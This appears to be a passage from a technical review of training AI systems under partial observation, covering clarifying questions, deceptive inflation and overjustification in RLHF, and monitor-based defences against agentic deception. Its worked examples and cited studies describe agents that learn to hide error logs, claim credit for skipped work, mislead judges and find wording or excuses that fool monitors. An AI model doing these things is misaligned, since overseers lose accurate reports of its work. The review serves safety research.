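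Qwen3-4B averaged 0.481 on 13 measures from three benchmarks, compared with 0.416 under the best other training method. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455, compared with 0.410. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the information reward but without the outcome reward, it averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training. Rewarding information could teach a model to ask vague questions that draw long replies, but this mostly doesn't seem to have happened. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were questions about specific missing details and 12.4% were generic open questions.

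Questions are more useful when acting on a wrong guess would waste a lot of work. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to question the user before a research agent spends perhaps half an hour writing a report. In its POMDP, the hidden state is the user's full set of requirements, which doesn't change. These requirements come from 50 benchmark tasks. Some are details removed from the original requests, and others are extracted from the benchmark's grading criteria. A language model then expanded these into 2,347 turns of dialogue. The reward is high when a question resembles a requirement the model ought to ask about at that point, and when the message contains only one question. A second stage of training, with a simulated user, also penalises repeated and irrelevant questions.

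On the other 50 tasks, 36.4% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden requirement, and the questions covered 27.5% of the requirements. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's built-in clarification step were 11.3% and 7.0%. (The paper's definitions of the two measures appear to be swapped, but its discussion supports this reading.) Passing the clarified request to four commercial research agents raised the overall scores of their reports by 2.7 to 8.2 points. On a second benchmark, with mostly different subjects, report quality rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

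The larger gains partly follow from the design. Some of the hidden requirements came from the same criteria used to grade the reports, so uncovering one led almost directly to a higher score. The model also always asks questions for a fixed number of turns, nine in the main experiments, and is not penalised for questions that are new and relevant. This training can therefore teach a model what to ask, but not when it knows enough to stop, which was the decision in the workshop example. Asking more questions did have a downside, as raising the limit from nine to twelve barely increased the coverage of requirements and lowered the quality of the reports.

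A model can also respond to missing information by declining to answer, which *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* rewards as much as a correct solution. In a fraction $m$ of the training conversations, the last pieces of the problem never arrive, and the model earns a reward of 1 only by replying "Abstain". Training starts with conversations of two pieces and moves up to five as the model improves. The paper treats the task as an MDP, and the next piece arrives whatever the model writes, so abstaining gains no information and only keeps a premature answer out of the conversation.

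The choice of $m$ greatly affected a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "Accuracy kept" is accuracy on problems given in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy on the same problems given all at once.

| Training | Accuracy kept (%) | Incomplete problems declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| $m = 0$ | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| $m = 0.1$ | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| $m = 0.3$ | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| $m = 0.5$ | 27.4 | 92.8 |

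The decline at high $m$ follows from the reward. Before training, the model solved 44% of maths problems delivered in pieces. At $m = 0.5$, always answering would give it an average reward of 0.22 per conversation, and always abstaining would give it 0.5. At $m = 0.1$, the figures are 0.40 and 0.1. The fraction of incomplete problems, $m$, therefore acts as a prior chosen by the developers for how often a user has left something out.

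### The assumed user and the assumed prior

Each of these methods assumes a distribution of goals, and nearly all also assume a model of how people with those goals behave. If either is wrong, the trained model can be confidently wrong about when to ask the user a question.

Underestimating how ambiguous users' requests are can reduce reward more than overestimating it. Suppose the likelier goal is correct 95% of the time in the training tasks, so the best policy is to answer at once. If the likelier goal is correct only 60% of the time for real users, this policy earns an expected reward of 0.6, when asking first would earn 0.9. With the opposite error, the policy asks unnecessarily and earns 0.9 instead of 0.95. Developers who are unsure of the prior should therefore lean towards more ambiguous training tasks, as long as asking a question reduces reward only slightly and users answer.

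If a fraction $q$ of users leave instead of answering the assistant's question, asking is worth $1 - q - 0.1$, and guessing is better when $q$ exceeds 0.3. Training with simulated users who always reply gives no estimate of $q$.

Users may also omit the month out of habit, without expecting the assistant to infer anything from it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares robots that assume people are teaching them with robots that assume people act as if nobody were learning from them. It proves that wrongly assuming people aren't teaching gives better results than wrongly assuming they are. An assistant that reasons "she would have named the month if she meant March" makes the riskier assumption, that the user is teaching it.

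A user may not know their own goal either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who are still discovering what they like while a robot sees only their choices. They find that people who do better alone are not always easier to help, because choices that reveal what a person has just learned can be more useful to the robot.

Evidence about robustness is limited. Kong and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user and tested with GPT-4.1. Scores didn't fall, and on the customer-service benchmark they rose from 0.173 to 0.215. But both simulators cooperate, and GPT-4.1 is the more capable of the two, so the test provides little information about impatient or confused users. Of these experiments, only the Minecraft study trained an assistant on simulated people and then measured how much it helped real ones. It succeeded with a human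 model built from only 18 sessions, but it covered one narrow activity with a visible record of every action.

Ordinary preference training makes similar assumptions, since it relies on the Bradley–Terry model of raters and a fixed set of prompts. But it doesn't need to predict what a user will say next, which is the least tested part of the simulators.

Two lines of work try to rely on fewer assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies an assistant that interacts repeatedly with a person and sees only the person's actions. It gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees on how far the assistant falls short of the best pair of policies in hindsight. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains the assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, without inferring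 goals or needing a prior over them. This works in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. For the workshop request, it would favour an assistant that kept both schedules easy to change, but it wouldn't determine which one to update.

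## What happens when human evaluators see only part of what the model did?

In the workshop session, the user rated the work without opening the file, so she didn't know that the assistant had deleted a row. Models of unstated goals don't cover this case, because in those models the assistant lacks information and whoever supplies the reward knows what happened.

This problem predates language-model assistants. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball by comparing videos. Evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models training with evaluators who see only part of what happened, and works out how it affects the policy.

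### A belief about what happened

The formal model starts from an MDP in which each state has a reward. A run is a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ with return $G(\vec{s})$. The policy sees each state, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a line in a log, and so sees the run as a sequence of observations $\vec{o}$.

From the observations, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, a probability for each run that might have produced them. The evaluator then values the observations by the expected return under that belief:

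$$G_B(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

When comparing two runs, the evaluator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns as the strengths:

$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\big(G_B(\vec{o}) - G_B(\vec{o}\,')\big).$$

The evaluator's belief can be any distribution, including a badly mistaken one. Lang and colleagues consider this model of human evaluators optimistic, because real people don't compute expected values and would make other errors as well.

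### What ordinary training learns

If the evaluator sees everything, the comparisons contain all the information that training needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing one run over another determines the difference in their returns. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the return function up to an additive constant, as Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023. They may not determine the rewards of single states, but the best policy depends only on returns, and adding a constant doesn't change it.

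Ordinary training applies the same inversion when the evaluator sees only part of the run. If each state always produces the same observation, written $O(\vec{s})$ for a whole run, the learner infers

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = G_B\big(O(\vec{s})\big),$$

the value that the evaluator places on what the run looked like. The inversion fails when observations are partly random, because the choice probabilities then average over several observations, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

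Reinforcement learning then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, when it should maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$. Rearranging the sums makes the difference clear:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

Here $P^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ is how often the policy produces the run, and $B^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ is the average probability the evaluator gives it. Ordinary training therefore makes the evaluator believe that good runs happened. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since its implicit reward also fits the evaluator's choices.

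### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes about a run with two quantities, the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

Averaging over a policy's runs gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$. They then define two failures by comparing a policy $\pi$ with a better one, $\pi^*$:

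- Deceptive inflation means that $\pi$ has a higher average overestimation error than $\pi^*$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the evaluator is more often wrong in its favour.
- Overjustification means that $\pi$ has a lower average underestimation error than $\pi^*$ and a lower true return $J$. It gives up real value to make its good work visible.

Informing the evaluator is usually good, but overjustification does so at the expense of the task itself. For example, a PhD student might meet with an adviser for one hour a week and need only 15 minutes to explain last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

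Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive under a borrowed definition, in which deception is the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A training algorithm can cause this without the model intending to mislead anyone.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi^*$ have the highest true return and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, and suppose neither policy maximizes both. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

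The proof is short. For every run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over runs gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower $J$ is called overjustification.

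Lang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves, but most of their argument still holds with it. If each policy instead maximises its own objective minus the same penalty, the trained policy scores higher than the other on the penalised $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower on the penalised $J$. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the penalties, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is still larger for the trained policy, and overestimation must have risen or underestimation fallen.

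The theorem describes a change relative to the best policy. It doesn't imply that the trained policy looks better than it is. Suppose outcomes worth 10 and −100 look the same to an evaluator who thinks them equally likely, so both seem worth −45. Two other outcomes, worth 5 and 4, also look the same as each other, and both seem worth 4.5. Training avoids the first pair, and a policy that settles on the outcome worth 5 is slightly better than it looks. It is still 5 points worse than the best policy, because the evaluator can't tell the best outcome from the worst.

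### When hiding an error pays

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software in a terminal while the evaluator reads only the log. Installing a graphics driver gives a reward of 1. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver, for a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages when it tries to install CUDA. If that attempt fails, the reward drops by a further $r$, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

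A log that mentions the driver and nothing else has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let $q$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. With $r = 1$, the runs compare as follows:

| After installing the driver | Log | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | driver only | 1 | $1 - 6q$ |
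| CUDA succeeds | driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | driver only | −5 | $1 - 6q$ |

The evaluator scores a logged failure at −4. Training favors hiding the failure when $1 - 6q > -4$, or when $q$ is below 5/6 (about 83%). Even an evaluator who suspects that 80% of silent logs conceal a failure therefore teaches the agent to conceal failures. The chance of a successful installation doesn't affect the threshold, because a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent hides failures.

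In general the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the evaluator's penalty for concealment. It is 50% when $r = 5$ and 20% when $r = 20$. When $r = 0$, there is no penalty, and hiding is worthwhile at any belief short of certainty.

But more suspicion isn't always better. The table below gives the average returns of the three policies for CUDA install success rates of 50% and 10%, again with $r = 1$.

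| Chance of success | Policy | True return | Apparent return, $q$ = 50% | Apparent return, $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

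If the installation is likely to succeed, training with a suspicious evaluator produces the right policy, while training with a trusting evaluator produces one that hides errors. If it is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop after the driver. Training never produces that policy, whatever the evaluator believes, because stopping always leaves an ambiguous log, while attempting the installation with errors hidden leaves either the same log or a real success. With a trusting evaluator, the agent again learns to hide errors. A suspicious evaluator takes honest stopping for a likely cover-up, so the agent attempts the installation anyway to show that it is hiding nothing, which is overjustification.

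In a second example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. The default settings log only errors, so a successful NumPy installation and no installation at all leave the same log. A verbose setting also records successes, but it lowers the reward by 1 because the evaluator dislikes long logs. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the reward, and half of attempts succeed. If the evaluator believes there is more than a 30% chance that a log without errors means NumPy was installed, training teaches the agent to skip NumPy and get credit for it anyway. Below 30%, training teaches the agent to use verbose logging, which gives up some reward so that the evaluator can see a successful installation. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default settings, but training never selects it, because skipping NumPy produces the same log as a successful installation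 without the risk of a visible error.

### Correcting for a known belief

These failures come from a learner that treats the evaluator as fully informed. A learner that knew the belief $B$ could interpret the choices correctly, and Lang and colleagues prove how much it could then recover. The comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and an ambiguity, which is the set of changes to the returns that meet two conditions:

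- The change averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, for every sequence of observations. In linear algebra, it lies in the kernel of $B$.
- The change is itself a sum of rewards for states. It lies in the image of $\Gamma$, the linear map that turns state rewards into returns.

The ambiguity is the intersection $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, as they do with full observation.

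In the CUDA example, the evaluator's comparisons are consistent with more than one set of values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner could add 1 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtract 1 from the value of ordinary success without changing any comparison, so it has no evidence against these altered values. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors would then score 3.5 and logging them 3.0, the reverse of the true order.

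The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't distinguish a quiet success from an agent that stopped. The states in a stopped run also appear in runs with unmistakable logs, so comparisons between those runs determine the value of stopping. The evaluator's opinion of the silent log then determines the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on both examples. They fitted a reward for each state to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities over all 28 pairs of runs, then computed the best policy under those rewards. All four settings used $r = 1$.

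| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Best policy | Ordinary learning | Learning with the belief known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Skip NumPy | Install quietly |
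| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

Ordinary learning failed in all four settings, and the corrected version succeeded in three. The two NumPy settings have no ambiguity about the return function, so success there was guaranteed in principle. The CUDA settings do have ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. The experiment confirms the algebra on problems with about seven states, where the learner received the evaluator's exact belief. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary training does.

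The NumPy result depends on states that recur in different runs. In the token-level MDP of the single-episode model, each state contains the whole text so far, so every finished response is a distinct state. A reward on states can then represent any return function, so the condition about $\Gamma$ rules nothing out and the ambiguity is the whole kernel of $B$. For language models, reducing this ambiguity would require a restriction on which rewards are plausible, such as one based on the tendency of a neural network to score similar responses alike.

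A learner will know the evaluator's belief only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief is wrong by a small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to $\rho$. The multiplier can be large when the belief is close to one that leaves an ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping. An evaluator who gives quiet success a 90% chance values the silent log 4.5 above stopping. A learner that assumes 85% infers that quiet success is worth 4.5/0.85, or about 5.3, more than stopping. If the evaluator's true belief is 10% and the learner assumes 5%, it infers 10. The assumed belief is off by five percentage points in both cases, but the error in the inferred value is about 17 times as large in the second.

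### Beliefs about features

People don't hold a probability for every possible run, or sequence of states, of a computer system, and specifying those probabilities for them would be infeasible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the evaluator values each feature. Given an observation, the evaluator has a believed strength for each feature and estimates the return using the same weights.

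In the CUDA example, the features could be the driver, CUDA, a failure and concealment, with weights 1, 10, −5 and −1. If a log mentions only the driver, an evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure believes the feature strengths are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and values the log at 1 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −2. This matches the earlier calculation with far fewer beliefs to specify. If the evaluator gave numerical scores to the five possible logs, a learner that knew the believed strengths could solve for all four weights. The ambiguity disappears because these features don't distinguish the two ways of succeeding. This assumes the evaluator doesn't care about the difference, which can't be tested with this feedback.

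The framework also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand enough to judge it. Someone may read a whole attempted proof without being able to tell whether it has the feature "correct". The strength they believe this feature has then differs from its true strength, just as it would if a page were missing.

A developer doesn't know the evaluator's list of features either, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. They define an assumed belief model as covering the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. A covering model that also leaves no ambiguity can replace the true one. They prove that coverage holds if a linear translation exists from the assumed features to the evaluator's, consistent with the evaluator's beliefs about observations. They propose taking the assumed features from the internal representations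 of a large pretrained model, which may be rich enough to contain a person's concepts. They report no experiments on this proposal, and a representation rich enough to cover the evaluator's features is also more likely to leave an ambiguity.

### Reports that the model writes itself

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. Their CUDA agent can delete an error message but can't write "CUDA installed" into the log, although a language model that reports on its own work can make such a claim. They mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing, but they leave such cases out of the analysis.

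Adding the transcript to the state would let the formalism represent such reports, but the results would be worse. Suppose the agent can write a false report of success that looks the same as a true one. Let $v$ be the value the evaluator places on a success report, after allowing for the chance that it is false. An honest attempt that succeeds half the time, and otherwise reports a failure worth −4, has an average apparent value of $0.5v - 2$. A false report has an apparent value of $v$, which is higher whenever $v$ is above −4. If the evaluator is so suspicious that $v$ falls below −4, a real success looks worse than an admitted failure, so admitting failure at once looks better than the honest attempt, which is therefore not the best choice at any level of suspicion.

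An example in the paper's appendix has the same structure but is more general. It drops the Bradley–Terry model and lets the evaluator choose between observations with any probabilities. If the best action sometimes fails visibly, and a worse action always produces the same observation as the best action does when it succeeds, then no pattern of choices leads to the best action. The evaluator has to see more, because better judgement can't solve this.

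### An evaluator who knows the policy

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's belief stays the same whatever the agent does. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would not arise for an ideal evaluator who knew the policy and the environment's probabilities exactly and updated by Bayes' rule. Then $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$, because the evaluator's posterior beliefs, averaged over the observations the policy produces, equal the policy's true distribution over runs.

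Suppose the agent always suppresses errors and succeeds half the time. An evaluator who knows this values every silent log at −5, because it must hide a failure, and every success at 11. The average is 3, the true return. Logging errors scores 3.5, so training would choose it. If the agent always stopped after the driver, the same evaluator would value the same silent log at 1. Someone who knew the policy this well could judge it without looking at any logs.

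In practice, training changes the policy after the evaluators have formed their beliefs. Suppose 10% of silent logs hid a failure when contractors made their comparisons, and the contractors knew this. A reward model fitted to their choices gives hiding errors an apparent return of 5.7, against 3.5 for logging them. Reinforcement learning then produces an agent that hides every failure, but the reward model still scores silent logs as if only 10% of them hid one. New comparisons would correct this only if the contractors knew how often silent logs now hide failures, which they can't learn from the logs alone.

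Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator with fixed values and no mood or other inner state that carries over from one judgement to the next.

### Evidence from human judges and simulated outcomes

The best-known experiment with human evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Earlier studies had prompted models to deceive, trained them on malicious behaviour or used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues tested whether models learn to mislead people through ordinary training. People with limited time or expertise judged the models' answers to questions and programming tasks. They accepted wrong answers as correct more often after the models were trained with RLHF, and so overestimated the models' performance.

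If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the average underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. Wen and colleagues found a rise in wrongly accepted answers but did not show a fall in wrongly rejected ones, so their evidence supports inflation but doesn't settle whether overjustification occurred. Their study matches the theory only loosely, because the judges lacked time and skill, while the theorem concerns missing observations. The language models in the study also date from 2024.

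The most direct remedy is to show the evaluator more. *RLHS* (2025) delays the feedback and first shows the evaluator a simulation of what happens after the user takes the model's advice. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this produced models that were more useful to users than models trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction stayed high. The paper also reports some evidence that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set. It acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may be too little for long, multi-stage processes.

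In the formal model, a simulated outcome is one more observation, and it helps to the extent that it distinguishes runs that looked the same. Trying to run a program that needs CUDA would expose a false report of success. It wouldn't distinguish a run where the agent hid a failure from one where it never tried, because CUDA is missing in both, so an agent that suppresses its errors could still gain by doing so. The simulation must also start from what the model did, because one that starts from the model's description would leave the evaluator with the same false belief.

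### Training a monitor to expose deception

Often a full record of the run exists and the evaluator just doesn't read it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second language model to read it. Their game has three steps:

1. The agent completes a task and receives a reward $R_{\text{obs}}$ based on the part of the run that the evaluator sees.
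2. A monitor reads the whole run and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or states that there was none.
3. A verifier, which training doesn't change, scores the monitor's statement. A correct accusation earns $c$, a correct all-clear earns 0 and anything else earns $-c$.

The monitor's payoff is the verifier's score $V$, and the agent's is $R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$. In equilibrium, the monitor makes the highest-scoring statement about every possible run, including runs the agent never produces, and the agent chooses its best policy given that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor if the verifier is perfect, an honest policy achieves the highest true return, and $\lambda$ is large enough.

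In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and an evaluator who assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure, hiding errors raises the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. With $c = 1$, a monitor that exposes every hidden failure reduces the agent's return by $\lambda$ in half its runs, so the agent does better by leaving errors visible if $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The theorem's sufficient condition is stricter, requiring $\lambda$ above 3, because it compares the expected penalty with the whole overestimation error of 1.5.

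The experiments started from agents that reinforcement learning had already taught to exploit the reward. In role-playing tasks, the agent has a concealed motive or mistake and a user asks about it. In the search task it can look up the answers by a forbidden route, and in the shopping task it has two restricted tools. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent, in per cent:

| Training | Role-playing: deceptive replies | Search: correct without forbidden access | Shopping: success without restricted tools |
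|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | 30.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, mixed with general safety training | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1 | 35.1 | 76.6 |
| Agent monitors itself | 73.7 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Monitor and verifier, monitor not trained | 96.6 | 37.6 | 80.5 |
| Monitor and verifier, monitor trained | 7.2 | 47.4 | 85.9 |

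The trained monitor did best on every task. Li and colleagues report that deception under a fixed monitor first fell and later rose sharply, as the agent found wording that the monitor accepted and training reinforced that wording. Some agents invented respectable reasons for their actions, and others admitted what they had done but claimed that a deliberate act was an accident.

Their summary overstates the results. They describe deception as near 0% on all three tasks, but between 6% and 9% of role-playing replies remained deceptive across the three agents. They also say that reinforcement learning on the task drove deception to nearly 100% everywhere, but in role-playing it fell from 69.0% to 30.9% for this agent. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the role-playing replies and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples, so its error rate is about as large as the deception rate it found.

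Much of the average gains also comes from the smaller agents. On shopping, the trained monitor beat the best alternative by 50 and 64 points for the two 4-billion-parameter agents and by 5 points for Qwen3-8B. In role-playing, the gap was 54 points for Gemma-3-4B-IT and 11 to 13 points for the two Qwen agents.

Li and colleagues prove that their honesty result still holds when the verifier makes mistakes, under two conditions. The penalty must still outweigh what deception gains, and the verifier's expected score must be off by less than $c/2$ on every run and statement. They report measured errors of 0.18$c$ to 0.49$c$ for three verifiers and count all three as meeting the limit. But those figures equal twice the larger of two average error rates, one for rejecting valid accusations and one for approving false ones, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A verifier that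 is right on average but always accepts one particular excuse would break the condition, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning is likely to find that excuse.

The penalty $\lambda$ needed to deter deception also depends on the detection rate. Li and colleagues write that with task rewards between 0 and 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 offsets any gain from deception, but only if the monitor exposes the deception and the verifier confirms it. If they catch 76% of cases, the lowest rate among those three verifiers, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 1.3 to deter an agent that stands to gain a full point.

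In a further test, a 3-billion-parameter model monitored Qwen3-8B and did about as well as the larger monitor, with 5.6% deceptive replies in role-playing and 85.2% success in shopping. Li and colleagues present this as a weaker model supervising a stronger one. However, the verifier in their main experiments was Qwen3-8B, so a model as capable as the agent made the judgements that decided the penalties. The method also depends on the record containing the evidence, so it would catch a command that suppresses error messages but not harm that happens outside the record.

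## What if the reward is never observed, or changes during the interaction?

The user in the workshop session could have closed the window without clicking anything. The work would still have been good or bad, but the learner would have had no score for it. She might also have rated the same work differently in another mood, or come to want something else because of what the assistant told her. The single-episode model covers none of these cases.

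### Rewards that count but go unseen

In a monitored MDP, the reward always exists but the agent doesn't always see it. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, attach a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The combined model has these parts:

- The environment has states $s^E$, actions $a^E$ and a reward $r^E$, as in any MDP.
- The monitor has its own states $s^M$, actions $a^M$ and reward $r^M$, which is often a small cost for being observed. Its next state can depend on what happens in the environment.
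- A monitor function takes $r^E$, $s^M$ and $a^M$ and returns what the agent sees. This is either the true reward or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "no reward shown".
- The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of $r^E + r^M$, whether or not it sees $r^E$.

This monitor is any process that controls which rewards the agent sees, unlike the language model that Li and colleagues trained to accuse an agent of deception. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Unlike in a POMDP, where the state is hidden, the agent in a monitored MDP sees both the environment's state and the monitor's, but may not see the reward.

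A monitored MDP also differs from the setup in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, where the reward function itself is missing.

### Why missing differs from sparse

The single-episode reward is sparse, zero until the last token, but the learner sees all of it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a corridor to show why unobserved rewards make learning harder. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's starting cell, and a large coin lies at the right end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. With a high enough discount factor, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

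Many algorithms explore by optimism, which means they assume anything untried is valuable until experience shows otherwise. This works when the agent can see every reward, because it tries the small coin, lowers its estimate and moves on. When the coin's reward is hidden, the agent collects the small coin, sees $\bot$ and has no reason to lower the estimate. Both coins still look equally good, so it keeps taking the nearer one. It never pushes the button, because that has a known penalty.

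More frequent rewards don't help the optimistic agent. If every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small coin because doing so ends the penalties sooner. Parisi and colleagues instead send the agent to whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, and reduce this exploration over time. They prove that the method finds the best policy if the agent can reach every combination, the monitor never shows a false reward, and the agent can see every environment reward in at least one monitor state. The last condition would be hard for a deployed assistant to meet, since some users never rate anything.

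### What to assume about an unseen reward

A learner that receives $\bot$ has to decide what to use as the reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three choices on a simulated robot that waters plants. Watering a dry plant earns a reward of 1, and the robot can ask to be monitored for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The best policy is to water the plants and never ask, although the robot has to ask during training to learn the reward for watering.

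- Counting unseen rewards as zero taught the robot to ask at every step. Under this rule, watering a dry plant is worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it.
- Skipping steps with unseen rewards taught it to ask whenever it watered.
- Training a reward model on the visible rewards, and using its predictions everywhere, led to the best policy.

In another test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. Exploration cannot show whether the robot should water plants on the right, so the problem is formally unsolvable. The reward model generalised from the left half, and the robot watered both halves properly. Standard preference training relies on similar generalisation, because its reinforcement learning stage uses prompts that no person has labelled.

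Generalisation fails when the unseen cases differ in ways that affect the reward. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti only in the unmonitored half, the robot watered them about as often as other plants, although each watering carried a one-point penalty that the robot never observed.

Kazemipour and colleagues more cautiously assume that rewards the agent can never see are as low as possible. In their example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent never sees, which could be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The cautious agent takes the gold and misses the treasure chest if there is one. This policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it's the best policy if every unseeable reward has its lowest possible value.

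Too much pessimism early on would keep an agent from trying actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two modes. In one, the agent tries to observe every reward it hasn't yet seen. In the other, it acts on optimistic estimates for rewards it has seen and assumes the worst case for those it hasn't. They prove that the algorithm approaches the minimax-optimal policy after a bounded amount of experience, and report that it learns faster than earlier algorithms in more than four dozen small test problems.

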